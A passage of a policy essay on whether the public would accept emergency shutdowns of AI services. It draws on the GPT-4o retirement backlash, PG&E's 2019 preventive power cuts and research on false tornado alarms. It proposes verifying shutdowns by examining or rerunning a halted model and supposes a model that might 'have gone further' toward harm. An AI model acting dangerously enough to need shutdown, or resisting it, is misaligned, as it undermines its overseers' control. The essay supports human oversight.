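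The lawsuit and the charge of regulatory capture both come from suspicion of the companies' motives, but they could prevent a slowdown in different ways. If the subscribers win, developers can't agree on one privately. If Sacks's view prevails in Washington, the government won't impose the one Amodei proposes. Each developer could still slow down alone but would risk losing customers to the others. Distrust could therefore prevent a coordinated slowdown that most of the public would support.

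A legislator can reduce the problem by judging a proposal by its terms instead of its author. She can ask which companies it covers, who writes the tests, and whether an agency could stop the company that wanted the law from training a model. A rule that passes these checks may be worth having even if Anthropic hopes to gain from it.

### Who would miss AI if it disappeared

In its survey of Americans, Anthropic also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. Roughly a quarter of the population expected significant disruption. The share was about a fifth among the 56% who worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, and about a third among the other 44%.

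The real figure may well be higher. Anthropic collected the answers in late 2025, and people have come to rely on AI more since then. Respondents could also describe only the disruption they foresaw. Someone who never opens a chatbot might say she wouldn't notice, even if her bank uses one to handle her complaints. But respondents were imagining the loss of all AI, whereas someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini that afternoon.

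The people with most to lose from a shutdown seem to be the least worried about AI. In the survey, the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than other people did, and were much less likely to want development slowed or stopped. Even so, 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of everyone surveyed.

Distrust of AI developers, usually seen as an obstacle to oversight, may make an emergency shutdown easier to accept. Someone who thinks OpenAI is greedy and reckless may be glad to see ChatGPT shut down, particularly if he never uses it. The hardest person to persuade may be a satisfied customer who trusts OpenAI and can't see why a federal department has interrupted her work.

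### What happened when OpenAI retired GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT the same day, without warning. One was GPT-4o, which had devoted users who liked its warm, chatty manner, and some thought of it as a friend. They protested loudly, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

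OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o in early 2026. In *Retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI o4-mini in ChatGPT*, it gave two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again, but this time the company retired the model on 13 February.

ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.1% could have been several hundred thousand people. Only paying customers could select GPT-4o, so the share was higher among those who had the choice. If one user in twenty paid, about 2% of paying customers chose it each day. That is still a small minority, but it includes people who felt they were losing a companion.

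The case shows that a small group of subscribers can reverse a company's decision within days when the company gave no notice and wants to keep them as customers. It doesn't show how people would respond to a safety warning, because OpenAI did not present the withdrawal as an emergency. If the model had been dangerous, restoring it would have defeated the purpose of withdrawing it. A government order would protect the company from that pressure, though the protesters would then direct their anger at the government.

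A company saves on maintenance when it retires an old model, so its users have some reason to doubt any safety explanation for doing so. They would have less reason to doubt the explanation if the company switched off its newest and most profitable model.

### California's preventive power cuts

Few modern governments or companies have tried to prevent a disaster by deliberately cutting off a service that millions of people needed. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies electricity to much of northern California, did so in October 2019. Forecasters expected strong, dry winds, and a fallen power line could have started a wildfire. On 9 October, PG&E began cutting off power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses, affecting over two million people. Later that month, it cut off more than 900,000 homes and businesses.

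PG&E itself decided to cut the power. The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, allowed utilities to cut power for safety, but required them to warn customers and report afterwards. PG&E handled the warnings badly. Its website crashed as people checked whether they would lose power, and some of its maps were wrong. Over the three largest cuts that autumn, it failed to warn about 50,000 customers in advance, along with about 1,100 who needed electricity for medical reasons.

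People already had good reason to distrust PG&E. One of its transmission lines had started the Camp Fire of November 2018, which killed 85 people, and the company had filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of its wildfire liabilities. Governor Gavin Newsom blamed the power cuts on decades of greed and mismanagement. On this view, customers lost power because PG&E had not maintained its equipment.

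PG&E's incentives made that suspicion worse. The company could owe billions of dollars if its lines started a fire, while its customers bore most of the harm from an unnecessary shutoff, in spoiled food, closed shops and medical devices without power. A utility in that position will tend to cut the power too readily, even if everyone who works there is honest.

An AI developer has nearly the opposite incentive, because it loses revenue for every hour its chatbot is down. Users should therefore find a developer's decision to shut down fairly believable, and worry more that it will wait too long. They have more reason to be suspicious when the order comes from a government that loses no money from the interruption, or when a competitor has asked for it.

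In 2020 the regulator told utilities to restore power within 24 hours of the danger passing where they could, and to work more closely with local governments. In 2021 it ruled that until utilities did better at weighing the harm of cutting power, they could not later recover from customers the revenue they lost during preventive cuts. This gave PG&E a financial reason to keep the cuts small. The regulator also penalised PG&E $106 million for its conduct in 2019, about $86 million of which the company had already credited to customers.

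By 2021 the cuts affected fewer than a tenth as many customers as in 2019, partly because PG&E had installed switches that let it isolate smaller areas, and partly because the weather was milder. There seems to be no series of polls showing whether people also became more willing to accept a cut, and fewer complaints might mean only that fewer people lost power.

Research on the public's response is mixed. *The effect of public safety power shut-offs on climate change attitudes and behavioural intentions* (Mildenberger et al., 2022) compared people who had lost power in 2019 with those in similar neighbourhoods who had not. Those who had lost power blamed the utility rather than any level of government, and were more interested in buying a fossil-fuel generator. *Poor Air Quality during Wildfires Related to Support for Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (Zanocco et al., 2022) linked support for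 the shutoffs to having breathed wildfire smoke.

If the generators are a guide, people who lose an AI service once may prepare for the next shutdown by installing a model on their own computers, where no company or department can switch it off. The smoke suggests that people tolerate an interruption better when they have experienced the danger themselves. Most chatbot users have not experienced a comparable danger, since the Hugging Face breach did them no obvious harm.

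### What false alarms do to the next warning

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which makes them a useful test of whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, with other factors held equal.

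That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to the warnings. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2015) filled part of that gap with a large regional survey. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. These opinions partly reflected the warnings and tornadoes that respondents' own areas had experienced. As the title implies, both needless warnings and failures to warn can damage trust.

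Other researchers have found no such effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Respondents had little idea how many of their county's warnings were false, and the true rate did not predict whether they took shelter. Dow and Cutter's *Crying Wolf* (1998) found little sign that an unnecessary evacuation for one hurricane in 1996 discouraged Carolina residents from leaving for another later that summer.

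Together, these studies suggest that false alarms can do serious harm but that people forgive many of them. They probably forgive more when the disruption is small. Spending twenty minutes in a basement is a nuisance, but a company that loses its customer service software for a week may lose customers for good.

The harm would also differ because users, unlike households deciding whether to take shelter, have no say when a developer switches off a server. After a few needless shutdowns, they would be more likely to complain to their representatives, and the government might lose the power to order another.

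False alarms are hard to avoid when the possible disaster is very costly. Suppose that shutting down a service costs $200 million and would certainly prevent a possible $10 billion disaster. The shutdown is worth ordering whenever the chance of disaster is above 2%, because 2% of $10 billion is $200 million. An official who orders one each time the chance reaches 5% is therefore deciding sensibly, even though in 19 out of 20 cases no disaster would have happened anyway.

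### When nothing happens afterwards

If an official orders 20 emergency shutdowns and only the last one prevents a disaster, the public sees no disaster in any of the 20 cases, so all of them look like false alarms. Someone who trusts the official may believe that one of them saved lives, but someone who doesn't has no evidence that could change his mind.

Politicians get little credit for preventing disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. An official who shuts down a chatbot can expect even less credit, because voters will have felt the disruption themselves.

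PG&E had a partial answer to this problem. Its crews inspected the lines before restoring power, and after the first cut of October 2019 they reported more than 100 cases of damage or danger, such as branches lying across wires. Any of these might have started a fire if the line had been live. These reports were much better evidence than the absence of a fire, though they came from the company that needed to justify the cut.

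After an AI shutdown, investigators could look for similar evidence by studying the records of what the model was doing when it stopped, or by running it again in a sealed environment to see whether it would have gone further. An outside body such as METR would be more convincing than the developer or the department that gave the order. If the evidence explained how to attack a power station, it might still be too dangerous to publish in full, and the public would have to rely on the investigators' conclusion.

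A government could also say in advance which test results would lead it to order a shutdown, and let each order lapse after a few days unless an independent panel renewed it. People could then check whether the model had produced those results, which is easier than establishing whether a disaster would have followed. The time limit would reassure people who suspect that a temporary order is meant to punish a company the president dislikes.
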